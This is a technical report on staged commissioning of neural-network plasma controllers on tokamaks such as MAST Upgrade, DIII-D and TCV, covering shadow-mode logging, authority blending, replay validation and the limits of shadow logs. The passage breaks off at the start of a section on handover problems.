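# Shadow-mode testing and staged commissioning of learned controllers on tokamaks

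## Tokamak control and the three stages of commissioning

A tokamak is a doughnut-shaped machine that uses magnetic fields to hold a plasma, a gas so hot that its atoms have separated into charged particles. Physicists build tokamaks to study nuclear fusion, in which light nuclei join and release energy. The US Department of Energy dates the first one, the Soviet T-1, to 1958. A plasma moves too fast for a human operator to steer, so computers steer it, mostly with simple feedback formulas that engineers tune by hand. Neural networks can do some of this work. *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators* (Marshall, Jones and colleagues, 2026) traces the idea to work published in 1995, though most of the experiments date from the 2020s.

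A laboratory can commission such a network in three stages. It can first run the network alongside the existing controller and only log its commands, then let it control some of the equipment within limits, and finally let it control everything the task requires. This report covers campaigns on four machines: TCV in Lausanne, DIII-D in San Diego, KSTAR in Daejeon and MAST Upgrade in Culham, England.

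### Coils, beams, microwaves and gas

Charged particles tend to follow magnetic field lines, so a field that closes into a ring has no ends for them to escape through. *The Tokamak* (Voss, 2026) explains why a plain ring still fails to confine them. The field weakens with distance $r$ from the centre of the ring, as $B = \mu_0 N I / 2\pi r$ for $N$ turns of coil carrying current $I$. This unevenness makes particles drift up or down, and the drift sets up an electric field that spoils the confinement. Twisting the field solves the problem because a particle on a spiralling line passes through both the top and the bottom of the ring, so its drift averages out.

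A tokamak confines its plasma with three sets of coils. The toroidal field coils wrap around the ring-shaped plasma and make the field that runs the long way around it. The central solenoid, a coil in the hole of the ring, drives a current through the plasma, and that current's magnetic field adds a twist to the field. The poloidal field coils, large horizontal hoops, hold the plasma in position and shape it.

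The solenoid works like one half of a transformer, with the plasma as the other half. Walker, De Vries and colleagues, in *Introduction to Tokamak Plasma Control*, give a simplified circuit equation:

$$M\dot I_c + L_p\dot I_p + R_p I_p = 0$$

Here $I_c$ is the solenoid current, $I_p$ the plasma current, $M$ the mutual inductance between the two, and $L_p$ and $R_p$ the plasma's own inductance and resistance. To hold $I_p$ constant, $I_c$ must keep changing at the rate $-R_pI_p/M$. No coil can carry unlimited current, so a discharge that relies on the solenoid must end.

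The plasma current also heats the plasma, as a current heats a wire, but this heating weakens as the temperature rises because the plasma's resistance falls. ITER's *External heating systems* puts the limit of this method at 10 to 15 million °C, about a tenth of what ITER, the international tokamak under construction in southern France, requires. Neutral beams supply more heat with fast uncharged atoms, which cross the magnetic field freely and give up their energy in collisions. Beams that point along the ring also make the plasma rotate. Microwaves heat the electrons, and steerable mirrors can aim the microwaves at one small region, for instance to suppress an instability there. Gas valves let in fuel, which raises the density.

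### The course of a discharge

Tokamaks work in pulses, which physicists call discharges or shots. The DIII-D example in Walker and colleagues' introduction lasts six seconds. Before time zero, the toroidal coils reach full field, valves puff in deuterium (heavy hydrogen), and the solenoid reaches its maximum current. Formation begins at time zero, when the power supplies drive the solenoid current down fast. The resulting electric field accelerates stray electrons, which knock more electrons off the gas atoms until the gas conducts. The plasma current then climbs for about a second (ramp-up), stays level until about five seconds (flat-top), and falls during the last second (ramp-down).

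The ramps are hazardous. *A Simple Model of Current Ramp-Up and Ramp-Down in Tokamaks* (Fitzpatrick, 2025) describes how the plasma begins as a small round column against the wall, then widens and stretches as its current grows. If the current rises too quickly, too much of it flows in the outer plasma, and if it falls too quickly, too much stays in the core. Both distributions make instabilities more likely, and these can end in a disruption, in which the plasma collapses and releases its heat and magnetic energy into the machine. *Production of high-quality plasma discharges via real-time control of plasma current ramp-up* (2026) reports that the current on India's ADITYA-U tokamak often departs from its programmed course during ramp-up.

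### Fast loops and slow loops

The plasma control system (PCS) is the set of real-time computers and programs that read the sensors and command the coils, heating and gas. MAST Upgrade, DIII-D and KSTAR all use versions of one framework from the company General Atomics. Any tokamak needs at least three feedback loops, for the plasma's current, its radial position and its vertical position. The usual choice for each is a proportional-integral-derivative (PID) controller, which computes a command $u$ from the error $e$ between target and measurement:

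$$u = K_P\,e + K_I\!\int e\,dt + K_D\,\dot e$$

An engineer can adjust the three gains $K$ from one shot to the next. More refined methods exist, but few tokamaks use them routinely. Walker and colleagues explain that when a sophisticated controller misbehaves, somebody in the control room has to understand the mathematics to repair it, so operators under time pressure go back to PID.

Vertical position is the hardest of the three to control. Plasmas that are taller than they are wide reach higher pressure, but the field that stretches them also makes them unstable, because a small upward displacement produces an upward force. The motion induces currents in the surrounding metal that slow the drift, and a fast feedback loop, called vertical stabilisation, has to stop it. Growth rates reach about 1,000 per second on some tokamaks. At that rate a displacement grows 2.7-fold every millisecond.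 A controller running at 10 kHz issues ten commands in that time, and one running at 4 kHz issues four.

No sensor measures the plasma's outline directly, so the PCS must infer it by equilibrium reconstruction before it can control the shape. It searches for the current distribution that balances magnetic force against plasma pressure and best fits the magnetic measurements, of which most tokamaks have a few hundred. *A tutorial on inversion-based shape control with design application to NSTX-U* (Wai, Boyer and colleagues, 2026) describes one of the most common designs for the shape controller. Engineers compute in advance a sensitivity matrix $S$, which describes how each shape parameter responds to each coil current. The controller then converts a desired change in shape $\Delta P$ into a change in coil currents $\Delta I = S^{+}\Delta P$, where $S^{+}$ is the pseudoinverse, a generalization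 of the inverse to non-square matrices.

In the campaigns covered here, these magnetic loops run at 4 to 20 kHz. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025) report 4 kHz for shape and 20 kHz for vertical position on DIII-D, and MAST Upgrade controls shape at 10 kHz. TCV's classical scheme uses nested loops over a wider range, at 50, 10 and 1 kHz, while the learned controller tested there ran at 10 kHz.

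Pressure, rotation and many instabilities inside the plasma are controlled on a slower cycle than the plasma's position, so a network in this role has far more time to compute. Rothstein and colleagues (2025), in *Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D*, aimed for a cycle of 5 to 50 ms. Much of the slowness comes from the hardware. Fitted profiles of temperature and rotation arrive about every 20 ms. Beams and microwave sources deliver intermediate power by switching on and off, so a new power level has to be averaged over about 10 ms. Turning a microwave mirror takes effect over about 100 ms.

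The interlocks sit above all the controllers. They are separate protection systems that shut equipment down when a limit is crossed. Such a trip, triggered by probes in the machine, cut short one of MAST Upgrade's test discharges in 2026. The PCS also has its own limits at a lower level. On DIII-D, for example, a lower-level program can reject a request for beam power that exceeds its configured limits, whichever controller made the request.

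### Where learned controllers come from

One way to train the network is reinforcement learning in a simulator. A training program lets the network issue commands to a simulated plasma, scores the result and adjusts the network to raise the score. Subbotin and colleagues gave a plasma a score of 1 if it matched the target shape, and a score closer to 0 the worse the match. They varied the starting temperatures and coil currents and added noise to the simulated sensors so that the network would not depend on one version of the plasma. Training took less than a day on 512 processor threads. The finished network maps raw magnetic signals to coil commands without equilibrium reconstruction.

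Past discharges are another source of training data. *Multi-Timescale Dynamics Model Bayesian Optimization for Plasma Stabilization in Tokamaks* (2025) uses about 15,000 recorded DIII-D discharges to model how the plasma responds, and limits both its data and its control to the flat-top. Recorded data capture behavior of the real machine that a simulator may miss, but they are sparse for conditions that operators rarely ran.

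The third route keeps the feedback formula but replaces a slow physics code with a fast approximation. Marshall and colleagues did this on MAST Upgrade with neural networks that predict seven shape parameters from the coil currents, the plasma current and a few numbers that describe how the current is distributed. Small changes to the inputs yield the matrix $S$, so the PCS can invert a new matrix every 5 to 5.6 ms instead of following a schedule prepared before the shot. This report counts the networks as learned controllers because their output directly sets the commands, even though they never issue commands themselves.

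### A formula for authority

A single formula, adopted here as common notation, covers all the arrangements. The laboratories describe their set-ups in their own terms.

$$u = u_c + \Lambda\,\big(\mathrm{sat}(u_n) - u_c\big)$$

The vector $u$ holds the commands sent to the actuators, one entry for each. The classical controller or the pre-programmed plan would send $u_c$, and the learned controller would send $u_n$. The function sat limits each entry to a range with a fixed minimum and maximum. $\Lambda$ is a diagonal matrix whose entries $\lambda_i$ lie between 0 and 1. Suppose the classical command for one coil is 400 volts, the learned command is 900 and the upper limit is 600. The coil receives 400 volts when $\lambda_i = 0$, 450 when $\lambda_i = 0.25$ and 600 when $\lambda_i = 1$.

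In shadow mode, $\Lambda = 0$. The learned controller reads live measurements and computes $u_n$, which the PCS records, but the plasma responds only to $u_c$. Limited authority means that only some entries of $\Lambda$ are nonzero, the clamps are tight, or $\Lambda$ returns to zero after a short time. Full authority means that $\Lambda = I$, the identity matrix, for every actuator the task uses, with clamps no tighter than the hardware requires. A handover is a change in $\Lambda$ during the discharge. The formula has no term for how fast a command may change, so any rate limit has to be stated separately.

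On real machines, $u$ may be a coil voltage, or a request for coil current or beam power that other software still has to carry out. Setting $\Lambda = I$ over beam power gives the learned controller much less authority than setting $\Lambda = I$ over the coils that keep the plasma off the wall. On MAST Upgrade, operators choose between the learned and the scheduled matrix by shape parameter rather than by coil, so the entries of $\Lambda$ correspond to shape parameters, and the formula applies before the separate contributions add up to coil requests.

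### Two meanings of "open loop"

Engineers use "open loop" for two different arrangements. In shadow mode, the loop is open at the output because the controller computes commands from live measurements but does not send them to the actuators. In what is usually called feedforward, the loop is open at the input because the commands sent to the actuators do not depend on measurements.

A command that is only logged cannot harm the plasma, but a feedforward command drives the actuators with no feedback to correct it. According to an ITER lecture on plasma control, feedforward would be enough with a perfect model and no disturbances, but no one has either. Humphreys, Ambrosino and colleagues (2015), in *Novel aspects of plasma control in ITER*, judge pure open-loop drive "virtually always insufficient" to follow a planned course accurately, even for a plasma that is stable without control. A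 learned plan that runs without feedback can therefore have full command of its actuators, $\Lambda = I$, and still be "open loop". The terms "shadow mode" and "feedforward" avoid confusing this case with one in which commands are only logged.

### Why go in stages, and what it costs

Limited machine time is the most obvious reason to commission controllers in stages. Humphreys and colleagues estimate that DIII-D took several thousand discharges to bring its control of plasma position and shape to roughly the level required for ITER's first research phase, and ITER's plan at the time set aside about 1,200 for commissioning. Even a short trial competes with other work. Amorisco, Pentland and colleagues (2026) report in a companion paper, also titled *Real-time virtual circuits for plasma shape control via neural network emulators*, that they had too little time on MAST Upgrade to compare their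 learned method systematically with the conventional one. Shadow-mode tests can run during discharges that serve another purpose, and so can brief takeovers. Subbotin and colleagues designed their DIII-D module so that it could take over at the end of a shot, after other teams had what they needed.

Control failures can also damage the machine. Walker and colleagues warn that some could cost ITER many millions of dollars, even in its first, low-energy plasmas. Present machines tolerate far more, but operators cannot pause a shot to investigate a strange command, because the plasma is lost if control lapses for even a few milliseconds.

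Staging has its own price. Two controllers must run at once, on computers with strict time limits, and someone has to build and test the switch between them. Each stage also takes preparation and sometimes shots. The less obvious cost is that the stages test different systems, as a simplified model of vertical position shows. Let a displacement $x$ grow at rate $\gamma$ unless a coil opposes it, so that $\dot x = \gamma x + bu$, where $b$ is the strength of the coil's effect. Let both controllers push back in proportion, $u_c = -k_c x$ and $u_n = -k_n x$, with no clamp. Then

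$$\dot x = \big[\gamma - (1-\lambda)\,bk_c - \lambda\, bk_n\big]\,x$$

With $\gamma = 100$, $bk_c = 300$ and $bk_n = 60$, all per second, the bracket is −200 in shadow mode and the plasma is steady. The learned commands in the log have the right sign and are a fifth of the classical size, which an engineer could mistake for gentle control. At $\lambda = 0.5$ the bracket is −80, which is still stable because the classical controller supplies most of the feedback. The bracket turns positive above $\lambda = 5/6$, and at full authority the displacement grows 2.7-fold every 25 ms. With several coupled coils, two controllers that each stabilise the plasma alone may also fail to do so as a mixture, so a poor result under limited authority does not prove the network unfit for full authority.

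Laboratories weigh these considerations differently and don't have to go through every stage, so a controller's eventual success is not evidence that it ever ran in shadow mode. The MAST Upgrade team logged commands before acting on them, while on TCV a learned controller commanded all 19 control coils in the first reported experiments.

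## Replay and shadow mode: commands computed but not sent

The fullest published account of this stage comes from MAST Upgrade. Marshall and colleagues first played recorded discharges through their new software with no plasma in the machine. They then ran the software alongside the classical controller during three live shots and logged the commands the new software would have sent.

### From a trained network to a real-time program

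The team trained its networks in Python with the machine-learning library TensorFlow, but that version is unsuitable for a control system. Its calculation time is long and varies between calls, and it allocates memory as it runs, which can delay it at any moment. The MAST Upgrade PCS requires a program that allocates all its memory before the shot and then only calculates.

Marshall and colleagues considered several inference engines, which are programs that run a trained network. They ruled out three because these allocate memory during a calculation. They chose TensorFlow Lite for Microcontrollers, which is made for small embedded chips with similar restrictions, and built a C++ server around it. Before a shot, the server checks its input files and reserves about 1 GB of memory. During the shot, it reads measurements from memory it shares with the PCS and writes its results there.

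A predicted shape is not enough for the PCS, which needs the sensitivity matrix $S$. TensorFlow can differentiate a network exactly, but the microcontroller engine can't. The server therefore changes one coil current at a time by a small step $\delta_j$ and runs the network again:

$$S_{ij}\approx\frac{P_i(I_j+\delta_j)-P_i(I_j)}{\delta_j}$$

Here $P_i$ is a shape parameter and $I_j$ is the current in one coil. All other inputs are held fixed. Ross, Holt and colleagues (2026), who trained the networks, used steps of 6 to 70 amperes, depending on the coil, in one set of tests. MAST Upgrade has ten shaping coils, so each matrix takes at least eleven evaluations of a network.

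The server also averages the outputs of eight networks, which multiplies the computation. Ross and colleagues found the average more accurate than the best single network. When they requested a 5 mm shift in one shape parameter, the errors involving the strike point, where the plasma's exhaust hits the wall, reached 25% with one network and 15% with eight.

Marshall and colleagues timed the whole round trip, from sending the inputs to reading the results, on a development machine similar to the PCS hardware:

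| Test | Average | Slowest 1% take at least |
|---|---|---|
| No network, communication only | 0.65 µs | 1.2 µs |
| One network | 50 µs | 190 µs |
| Eight networks | 590 µs | 930 µs |

The shape controller runs a cycle every 100 µs. One network finishes within that time on average, but about 100 cycles a second would run late if the controller waited for each result. Eight networks can't finish within a cycle. The controller therefore never waits. It uses the latest matrix it has, while a separate processor core, running at 2 kHz, exchanges data with the server and computes the pseudoinverse.

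In the complete control software, a new matrix arrived only every 5 to 5.6 ms, eight to ten times slower than the bench average. Marshall and colleagues don't break down this difference. The 2 kHz core can pick up a result only every 0.5 ms, which would account for a small part of it. The team had also installed generic Linux programs not optimised for the PCS processors, and they expect optimised versions to reach the bench timings.

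There was already some evidence that a matrix 5 ms old is good enough. In a companion paper subtitled *dynamic validation in closed-loop simulations*, Pentland, Ross and colleagues (2026) had simulated MAST Upgrade discharges with a new matrix every 2 ms and every 20 ms. In both cases the controlled parameters stayed within about a centimetre of their targets. However, the simulations assumed that each matrix was ready the instant the measurements came in, so they tested slow updates but not the delay from computing each matrix.

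### Replaying shots 53000 and 53010

The team wrote a test suite that imitates the memory and data structures of the PCS, so that a development machine can replay a past shot from start to finish. They chose shot 53000, which had a tall, narrow plasma, and shot 53010, which used the Super-X divertor to send the exhaust along a longer path to the wall.

The tests covered seven scenarios with different operator settings. One setting determines which of the seven shape parameters enter the matrix before the PCS inverts it. Another determines which parameters then use the learned matrix and which keep the scheduled one. One scenario also took the four numbers that describe the plasma's internal profiles from the wrong shot.

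| Scenario | Shot | Settings |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 53000 | Baseline: all seven parameters inverted, learned matrix for every controlled parameter |
| 2 | 53000 | Profile numbers taken from shot 53010 |
| 3 | 53000 | Squareness gap, nose gap and strike point left out of the inversion |
| 4 | 53000 | Outer radius keeps the scheduled matrix |
| 5 | 53000 | Outer radius and X-point height keep the scheduled matrix |
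| 6 | 53010 | Baseline for this shot |
| 7 | 53010 | Squareness gap and nose gap left out of the inversion, strike-point parameters keep the scheduled matrix |

The X-point is the place at the edge of the plasma where the field lines cross and the exhaust separates from the core. The squareness gap is the distance between the plasma and a chosen point on the wall. The nose gap is a measure of where the exhaust enters the divertor.

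In every scenario the team compared two sets of coil-current requests. One came from the new PCS software. The other came from the original TensorFlow networks, running in a Python copy of the control scheme. Their measure was $R^2$, which is usually defined as

$$R^2 = 1-\frac{\sum_k (y_k-\hat y_k)^2}{\sum_k (y_k-\bar y)^2}$$

where $y_k$ are the values from one program, $\hat y_k$ those from the other, and $\bar y$ is the mean of $y_k$. A perfect match gives 1. At 0.95 the typical discrepancy is 22% of the signal's standard deviation, and at 0.99 it is 10%. Most of the replay tests reached 0.95 or more.

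The remaining difference between the two sets of requests was mainly a steady offset, which Marshall and colleagues trace to the replay itself. On the real machine, each sensor channel has an analogue-to-digital converter with its own offset and scaling, but the replay applied one offset and one scaling factor to all the channels. The resulting errors were small, but the team was comparing running totals of the requests, in which a constant error keeps growing. For instance, if a requested rate is wrong by 100 amperes per second, the total is wrong by 40 amperes after 0.4 seconds. Rapid jitter around the right value, however, averages out in a running total.

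### Three shots in shadow mode

A live shot removes the calibration problem because the measurements come through the real converters. In shots 53974, 53975 and 53976, the conventional algorithm controlled the plasma with its scheduled matrices. The new algorithm ran on the production PCS hardware, received the same measurements and computed how fast it would have changed the current in each coil. The PCS logged these rates but did not send them on.

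The team then fed the measurements to the TensorFlow networks, and the two sets of requests agreed with an $R^2$ above 0.99. This comparison was stricter than the replay in one way, because it used the requested rates rather than their running totals. The better match fits the explanation that the replay's calibration had caused the offsets, but the two results are not directly comparable because they use different measures.

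The timing was also satisfactory, at 5 to 5.6 ms per matrix. A full one-second shot produced 130 to 144 matrices, which implies the algorithm was active for about 0.7 seconds. Shot 53976 ended early, at 0.38 seconds, for reasons unrelated to the new software.

Shadow mode was easy to arrange here because the two algorithms already had to run side by side. The new algorithm overwrites selected entries in the conventional algorithm's matrix, so the conventional one has to run in the background even when the new one is in control. The first live shot with the learned matrices, 53996, came only twenty shot numbers after the last shadow run.

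### What the R² compares

The $R^2$ above 0.99 measures how closely the installed code matches an offline copy of the same networks, not how good the controller is. The comparison tests the conversion from TensorFlow to the microcontroller engine, the order of the inputs, the shared memory, the matrix inversion and the calculation of the requests. A mistake in any of these would probably have lowered the figure.

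Comparing the installed code's commands with the offline copy's would not have revealed a mistake in the networks. If the networks had wrongly learned that the plasma moves inward when it really moves outward, both the installed code and the offline copy would contain the error. They would agree on every command, each with the wrong sign, and $R^2$ would be 1.

The two copies also share some known simplifications. Amorisco and colleagues explain that the deployed system takes the profile numbers from earlier discharges, since it has no live estimate of them, and ignores the currents induced in the metal around the plasma. Any resulting loss of accuracy affects both copies equally.

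The evidence that the networks worked well came from simulation. Ross and colleagues generated about 1.7 million simulated plasmas for training and testing. They then requested small shifts in shape and solved the physics equations to see how the plasma would respond. For most shape parameters, the errors were between 1% and 5%. Pentland and colleagues then closed the loop in a simulator, with noise about as large as in real measurements. In another test, the shape stayed under control even though the networks received profile numbers from one shot while the simulated plasma followed another, in which a beam system had failed and the heating power was 1.8 instead of 3.2 megawatts.

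The shadow runs show that the program in the PCS is the one the team had simulated, so this evidence applies to the program on the machine. The team still relied on the simulator to predict how the real plasma would respond, and the simulator was good but not perfect. In one later live shot, the plasma lost its shape in a way that the pre-shot simulation had not reproduced.

Marshall and colleagues report no comparison between the learned requests and the classical ones. A comparison would have helped check signs and rough sizes, but would have been hard to interpret beyond that. The learned matrix is meant to differ from the scheduled one when the plasma strays from its planned course, so a disagreement could be either a fault or the intended improvement.

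### DIII-D, TCV and KSTAR

*Enabling Integrated AI Control on DIII-D* describes a "debug waveform", a signal that the user draws in advance and can switch on in place of a network's prediction. It lets engineers test whether the prediction reaches the next algorithm and whether that algorithm handles it correctly. They can see how the PCS reacts to a 90% risk of instability, for example, without waiting for a network to predict one. The debug waveform checks everything after the network's output, where shadow mode's checks end. However, if the next algorithm controls live actuators during a discharge, the invented prediction will move them.

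The tool belongs to a network that predicts edge-localised modes (ELMs), sudden bursts that throw heat and particles out of the plasma's edge. The experiments used a type of plasma that is normally free of ELMs, and the network had to predict the occasional ones that still occur. It estimates the probability of a burst within a time window that the user sets. Its inputs are measurements of turbulence, density, temperature gradients and light from the edge, along with the state of the beams, microwaves and gas. One calculation takes about 0.2 ms, and the median warning time is about 100 ms.

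The paper's overview of experiments lists this network's actuator as "None", but the network's prediction goes to an existing ELM-avoidance algorithm that determines the actuator response. Once that connection is live, a false alarm can change the plasma, so the network has some indirect control and is no longer in shadow mode. The team could easily have run the predictor passively first and counted its false alarms, but the paper doesn't say whether they did. It leaves the details of the experiment to a separate publication by Butt and colleagues.

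TCV has a documented shadow run of an observer rather than a controller. In *Experimental validation of a fast control-oriented, physics-informed surrogate model*, Grandin, Mele and colleagues (2026) trained a network to reconstruct the plasma equilibrium. It estimates the magnetic field in and around the plasma from 134 magnetic measurements and issues no commands. They gave it its own processor core so that it could run during shots without disturbing the working controller. The larger of two versions took 78 µs per estimate and the smaller took 20 µs. Both are fast enough for a 10 kHz loop, whereas the reconstruction code TCV now uses for shape control takes up to about 500 µs.

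In the flat-tops of 14 shots excluded from training, the larger version of the network had an average error in magnetic flux of 1.07 milliwebers, against 6.81 for the real-time code. Its errors in the magnetic field were slightly larger than the code's. Grandin and colleagues measured these errors against a slower offline calculation, which had also supplied the training data. As on MAST Upgrade, any error in the reference would go undetected, although here the reference is a physics code rather than a copy of the network.

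A shadow run is more informative about an observer than about a controller. The plasma has a definite shape at each moment, whichever controller is running, so engineers can check the observer's estimate afterwards. They can't check an unsent command this way, because its merit depends on what the plasma would have done next. Grandin and colleagues have so far closed the loop only in simulation, where three different controllers performed about as well with the network as with their usual observers. The team is preparing live tests.

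No shadow run of a learned controller on TCV, DIII-D or KSTAR appears to have been published. Wang, Mele and colleagues (2026), in *An Inverse Grad-Shafranov Neural Network Approach to Tokamak Magnetic Control*, describe closed-loop simulations followed by live shots on TCV. Subbotin, Sorokin and colleagues (2025), in *Reconstruction-free magnetic control of DIII-D plasma with deep reinforcement learning*, began with a live test in which the classical vertical loop helped hold the plasma. For KSTAR, Sabbagh (2023), in *First Real-Time Application of Disruption Event Characterization and Forecasting and Associated Research*, reports that the first real-time modules for forecasting disruptions ran in 2022, but a forecaster isn't a controller. Some of these teams may have run a controller in shadow mode for a few shots without reporting it, so we can't tell from the published record whether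 they skipped the stage.

### Faults that a log can reveal

Most of what goes wrong when engineers install new software is mundane, and a shadow log is good at exposing it.

Time stamps show which results were late, and timing the installed code can show which computations are slowest. On TCV, Grandin and colleagues found that computing exponentials took about 80% of the running time. They stored and reused the values, which cut the total nearly in half.

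Unit errors tend to be obvious. If the PCS supplies a coil current in kiloamperes and the network expects amperes, the input is wrong by a factor of 1,000, and the logged commands will differ greatly from those of an offline copy that received the right units. A reversed sign is harder to detect because it may be in both copies, but comparing the network's commands with the classical controller's log can reveal it. If the two controllers have the same target but consistently push in opposite directions, at least one of them is wrong.

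Calibration faults, such as the MAST Upgrade offsets, and missing signals are both reasons to use live shots as well as replay. A recorded shot usually has complete data, but during a live shot a diagnostic may fail or deliver its results late. The DIII-D software, for instance, checks that a temperature profile is above zero and that the newest data are not too old, and it doesn't run a network whose essential inputs fail such a check. A shadow log records how often this happens, and therefore how often the plasma would have gone without fresh commands.

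The log also shows whether the live inputs resemble the training data. Ross and colleagues published histograms of all 17 inputs to their networks, which they note can help identify live inputs outside the training range. Checking each input separately isn't enough, because a coil current and a plasma current can each be ordinary even if the combination never occurred in training. For this reason, Ross and colleagues also plotted inputs against outputs in pairs, and found that the training data cover irregular patches rather than full rectangles. Even a pairwise check can miss an unusual combination of three or more values.

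Commands beyond the limits are easy to find if the PCS records them before the safety software clips them. Marshall and colleagues logged the requests at that stage. After clipping, a request for ten times the permitted rate looks the same as a request for the maximum. This type of controller can produce large requests because some combinations of shape parameters respond only weakly to the coils, and the pseudoinverse compensates for a response ten times weaker with a current change ten times larger.

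### An unstable controller with a clean log

None of these checks can establish that the learned controller would keep the plasma stable. It may be too weak to hold the plasma alone, as in the earlier model of vertical position, and a calculation cycle by cycle shows how well a log can hide this. TCV's vertical loop runs at 10 kHz, so one cycle lasts 0.1 ms. Suppose that a vertical displacement grows at a rate of 1,400 per second, somewhat above the 1,000 per second that some tokamaks reach. In one cycle it grows by a factor of $e^{0.14}\approx 1.15$. Let $x$ be the displacement in one cycle, $x'$ the displacement in the next, and $u$ the movement that the command produces in between:

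$$x' = 1.15\,x + u$$

The classical controller sends $u=-0.35x$, so $x'=0.80x$ and any displacement soon dies away. A learned controller that computes $u=-0.12x$ would give $x'=1.03x$, so the displacement would grow by 3% per cycle. If this controller were in charge of the plasma, a displacement of 1 mm would grow to 10 cm in about 16 ms, compared with about 3 ms with no control.

In shadow mode nothing of the kind happens, because the classical controller keeps $x$ below 1 mm. The two commands rise and fall together with a correlation of exactly 1, and they never differ by more than 0.23 mm. To see how little that difference means, compare a second learned controller that pushes harder than the classical one:

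| Command | Next displacement | In charge of the plasma | Largest difference from classical | $R^2$ against classical |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $-0.35x$ (classical) | $0.80x$ | stable | | |
| $-0.12x$ (learned, weak) | $1.03x$ | unstable | 0.23 mm | 0.57 |
| $-0.60x$ (learned, strong) | $0.55x$ | stable | 0.25 mm | 0.49 |

The $R^2$ values are for $x$ with a mean of zero. Both learned controllers correlate perfectly with the classical one, and the unstable controller scores better than the stable one on the other two measures.

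An engineer who knows the factor 1.15 can still catch the error. The push has to be stronger than $0.15x$ to stop the growth, and the log shows one of only $0.12x$. But the factor has to come from somewhere, and an ordinary shadow log can't supply it. Write the plasma's behavior more generally as $x'=ax+bu$, with $a$ and $b$ unknown. Throughout the log $u=-0.35x$, so all that the data reveal is

$$a-0.35\,b=0.80$$

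The values $a=1.15$ and $b=1$ satisfy this equation, and with them the weak controller fails. The values $a=1.01$ and $b=0.6$ also satisfy it, but they describe a plasma that is only slightly unstable, and the weak controller stabilizes it, giving $x'=0.94x$. More shots of the same kind would not help, because they would all produce the same equation. To tell the two cases apart, the operators would have to disturb the coil command on purpose and measure the response, or rely on a simulator.

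The problem was milder on MAST Upgrade, where the classical vertical loop and the shape controller's gains stayed in place and only the matrix was new. If the plasma's true sensitivity matrix is $S_{\text{true}}$ and the learned pseudoinverse is $V_n$, a requested change $\Delta P$ produces an actual change $S_{\text{true}}V_n\,\Delta P$. The product $S_{\text{true}}V_n$ should be close to the identity matrix. Its size affects how strongly the loop reacts, and its off-diagonal entries determine how much a correction to one parameter disturbs the others. In shadow mode, no coil carries a current calculated with $V_n$, so logging the requests does not measure this product.

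### States that the learned controller never reaches

The example uses controllers with a constant gain. A network's gain can change with the size of the displacement, so it may respond strongly at 1 mm and hardly at all at 1 cm. The log contains only the displacements that the classical controller allows. The better that controller works, the narrower this range is, and the less useful the log is for predicting how the network would respond to larger displacements.

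Shadow mode can miss the effect of small errors because the plasma never responds to the learned controller's commands. At each cycle, the learned controller computes a command from the current measurements, but only the classical controller's command is sent. The log therefore contains single commands, each computed from a state reached under the classical controller. When the learned controller runs live, its earlier commands affect the states it must respond to later. A small bias that is harmless in one cycle can then carry the plasma, over hundreds of cycles, to a state that appears nowhere in the log.

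For example, coil currents are both a result of the commands and an input to the networks on MAST Upgrade and to Subbotin and colleagues' network on DIII-D. In shadow mode, the classical controller sets the measured currents, but a learned controller may settle on quite different ones when in control. When Subbotin and colleagues' controller controlled the shape in one DIII-D shot, the total coil current was 15% lower, which contributed to the plasma's outer edge moving closer to the wall. A shadow log of the same shot would have recorded the network's response to the classical controller's currents.

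Some controllers also take their own previous command as an input, and in shadow mode no value for this input is right. If the PCS supplies the command that the controller last computed, the measurements that follow won't match it, because the plasma received a different command. The PCS can instead supply the command that the plasma received, but the controller's input then contains a history of commands that it would not have produced itself.

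### Why an integrator winds up

The integral term of a PID controller, a running sum of the error, is also a problem in shadow mode. In normal operation, the growing command moves the plasma until the error shrinks to zero and the sum stops growing. In shadow mode the command isn't sent, so if there is a lasting error, the sum keeps growing until the shot ends.

A lasting error is quite likely even when the classical controller works well. The two controllers may use different sensors or define the plasma's position slightly differently, so that one computes an error of 0.5 mm when the other computes zero. If the integral gain is 200 volts per millimetre per second, a steady error of 0.5 mm adds 100 volts every second. After two seconds the logged command is wrong by 200 volts, although nothing is wrong with the shadow controller. If that controller took over at that moment, the coil would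 receive the extra 200 volts at once.

The design on MAST Upgrade largely avoids this. The learned and scheduled matrices both act on rates of change from the same shape controller, so there is no second integral of the shape error that could grow unchecked. The problem would return if someone summed the logged rates to estimate what the coil currents would have been, because the shape errors respond to the real currents, which follow the classical requests. Recurrent networks, which carry information from one cycle to the next, can also behave like integrators, but this is harder to detect because no single number in the network is labelled as the sum.

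Engineers can stop the growth by holding the integral at zero until the controller takes over. The log then shows the controller without one of its parts. Alternatively, they can make the integral $z$ follow the command that the plasma really receives:

$$\dot z = K_I\,e+\frac{u_c-u_n}{T}$$

The shadow controller's command $u_n$ includes $z$, and $T$ sets how quickly $u_n$ follows the classical command $u_c$. When the error $e$ and $u_c$ are steady, $u_n$ settles at $u_c+T K_I e$. With $T=10$ ms and the numbers above, the two commands end up 1 volt apart instead of 200. The added term produces this close match, which would be just as close even if the controller's proportional gain were far too small to hold the plasma.

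## Handover: passing control during a discharge

In all the live takeovers described here, the conventional system creates the plasma and the learned controller takes over later. The delay ranges from less than a tenth of a second on TCV to 1.6 seconds on HL-3, a tokamak in Chengdu, China. HL-3 and EXL-50U, a compact machine run by the company ENN in Langfang, were not part of the four main campaigns, but their teams have described the switch in unusual detail.

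### Why learned controllers start with an existing plasma

Plasma formation is hard to simulate. The usual training simulators calculate a balance between magnetic force and plasma pressure, so they can only start once a plasma exists. During the first milliseconds, the gas is still breaking down, and fast-changing fields drive large currents through the metal vessel.

These vessel currents also make the recorded data unreliable. Wu, Yang and colleagues (2024) trained their controller in a simulator learned from 832 past discharges (*High-Fidelity Data-Driven Dynamics Model for Reinforcement Learning-based Control in HL-3 Tokamak*). They found that shape calculations are often wrong during ramp-up, when the plasma current is low and the vessel currents are hard to compute, and they excluded ramp-up data below 100 kA.

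A later handover also gives training a known starting point. For TCV's 2022 experiments, the team started every simulated episode from the plasma expected at the handover, which they had reconstructed from an earlier shot. The real plasma would never match it exactly, so they varied the resistivity, pressure and current distribution. For DIII-D, Subbotin and colleagues used 119 starting states from five discharges to train one controller, and 2,230 from 14 discharges to train two later ones. They assumed that the network would take over during the flat-top, with the shape already close to its target.

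Controllers of more slowly changing quantities also take over partway through the discharge. In *Offline Reinforcement Learning for Rotation Profile Control in Tokamaks*, a 2026 paper on DIII-D, the network took over shot 203022 at 1.5 seconds, after the ramp-up had ended, and quickly adjusted the beams' torque to bring the rotation towards its target.

### What can go wrong at the switch

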